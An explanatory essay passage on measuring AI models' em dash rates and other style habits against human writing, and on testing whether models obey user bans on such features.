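The bullet points did not come back, but disclosure training restored most of the formal endings. After safety training, one answer in five contained stray foreign text, and Chinese characters accounted for the increase. A developer should therefore repeat the checks after every later stage of training, even one unrelated to style. An instruction might not have fixed the stray text. When Han was preparing the training data, telling the model "do not write in Chinese" had no effect on it, but blocking the characters during generation reduced the rate from 17.1% to zero.

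### Fewer em dashes than people use

The last check is whether the feature has become rarer than it is in human writing. GPT-6 Astra's default rate of em dashes is 88% below the rate Graphite found in human articles from before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 5 had no excess to correct, at least in articles, because it already used em dashes about as often as people did. The rate in Opus 5.5 is 99% lower than in Opus 5, or about one two-hundredth of the human rate.

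Removing the dashes did not make Claude's writing seem more natural overall. When Artificial Analysis compared the two Fable models on natural expression, the newer one had an estimated win rate of 25%. Anthropic's release announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), says testers found that the model communicates more clearly than earlier ones. Both can be true, since a short, direct reply may be clear without sounding natural.

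The lower score can't be attributed to the missing dashes, because the replies also became shorter and more direct. A tester could isolate the effect of the dashes by replacing only the em dashes in Fable 5.1's replies and asking judges to compare the edited replies with the originals.

### Human rates or none at all

Boggia aimed for the human rate because some uses of a feature make an argument clearer. A feature's absence could also become as recognisable as its overuse. A developer with this aim has to choose which people to imitate, and human habits are changing. 爱范儿 describes research on more than 730,000 hours of podcasts, which found that words ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in speech after its release. In a related experiment with 496 people, even a brief conversation with a chatbot could lead participants to reuse its characteristic words.

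Other people are trying to sound less like AI. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had put the em dash on a slide. This is only an anecdote, but shifts toward or away from AI style make recent writing a poor baseline. Texts written before ChatGPT avoid this problem, if they are from the same genre.

A model can match the average human rate of em dashes and still write unlike people. Freeburg's human writers differed widely in how often they used them, so a model that used about three in every 1,000-word essay would vary too little. Editing by models may reduce variety in other ways too. 爱范儿 cites a study of more than 880,000 texts in which rewriting by language models reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

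How often human writers use em dashes is irrelevant when a user has banned them. The user may be following a house style or may dislike the mark, and doesn't have to justify the request.

The two aims conflict only if the developer applies one fixed correction to every request, such as an adapter at constant strength. Otherwise, the developer can aim for the human rate by default and zero under a ban. Suppose human writers fill 3% of openings with em dashes. A model that matches this rate by default needs a ban strength, b, of about 3.2 to reach 0.13%, the rate at which 95% of essays with 40 openings contain no em dashes. A model with a default rate of 0.13% would already be there even if it ignored the ban (b = 0).

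Claude Opus 4.6 achieved this, with a b of at least 3.3 in Freeburg's essays. That result is better evidence of control than the newer Claude models' low default rates.

Even when testing for strict obedience, the tester has to decide what the ban covers. A user who bans em dashes may not want the model to alter a quotation that contains one. Someone who bans "not X but Y" as a flourish probably still wants to be told that a meeting is not on Tuesday but on Wednesday. Counting every match as a violation would reward the model for leaving out that correction.
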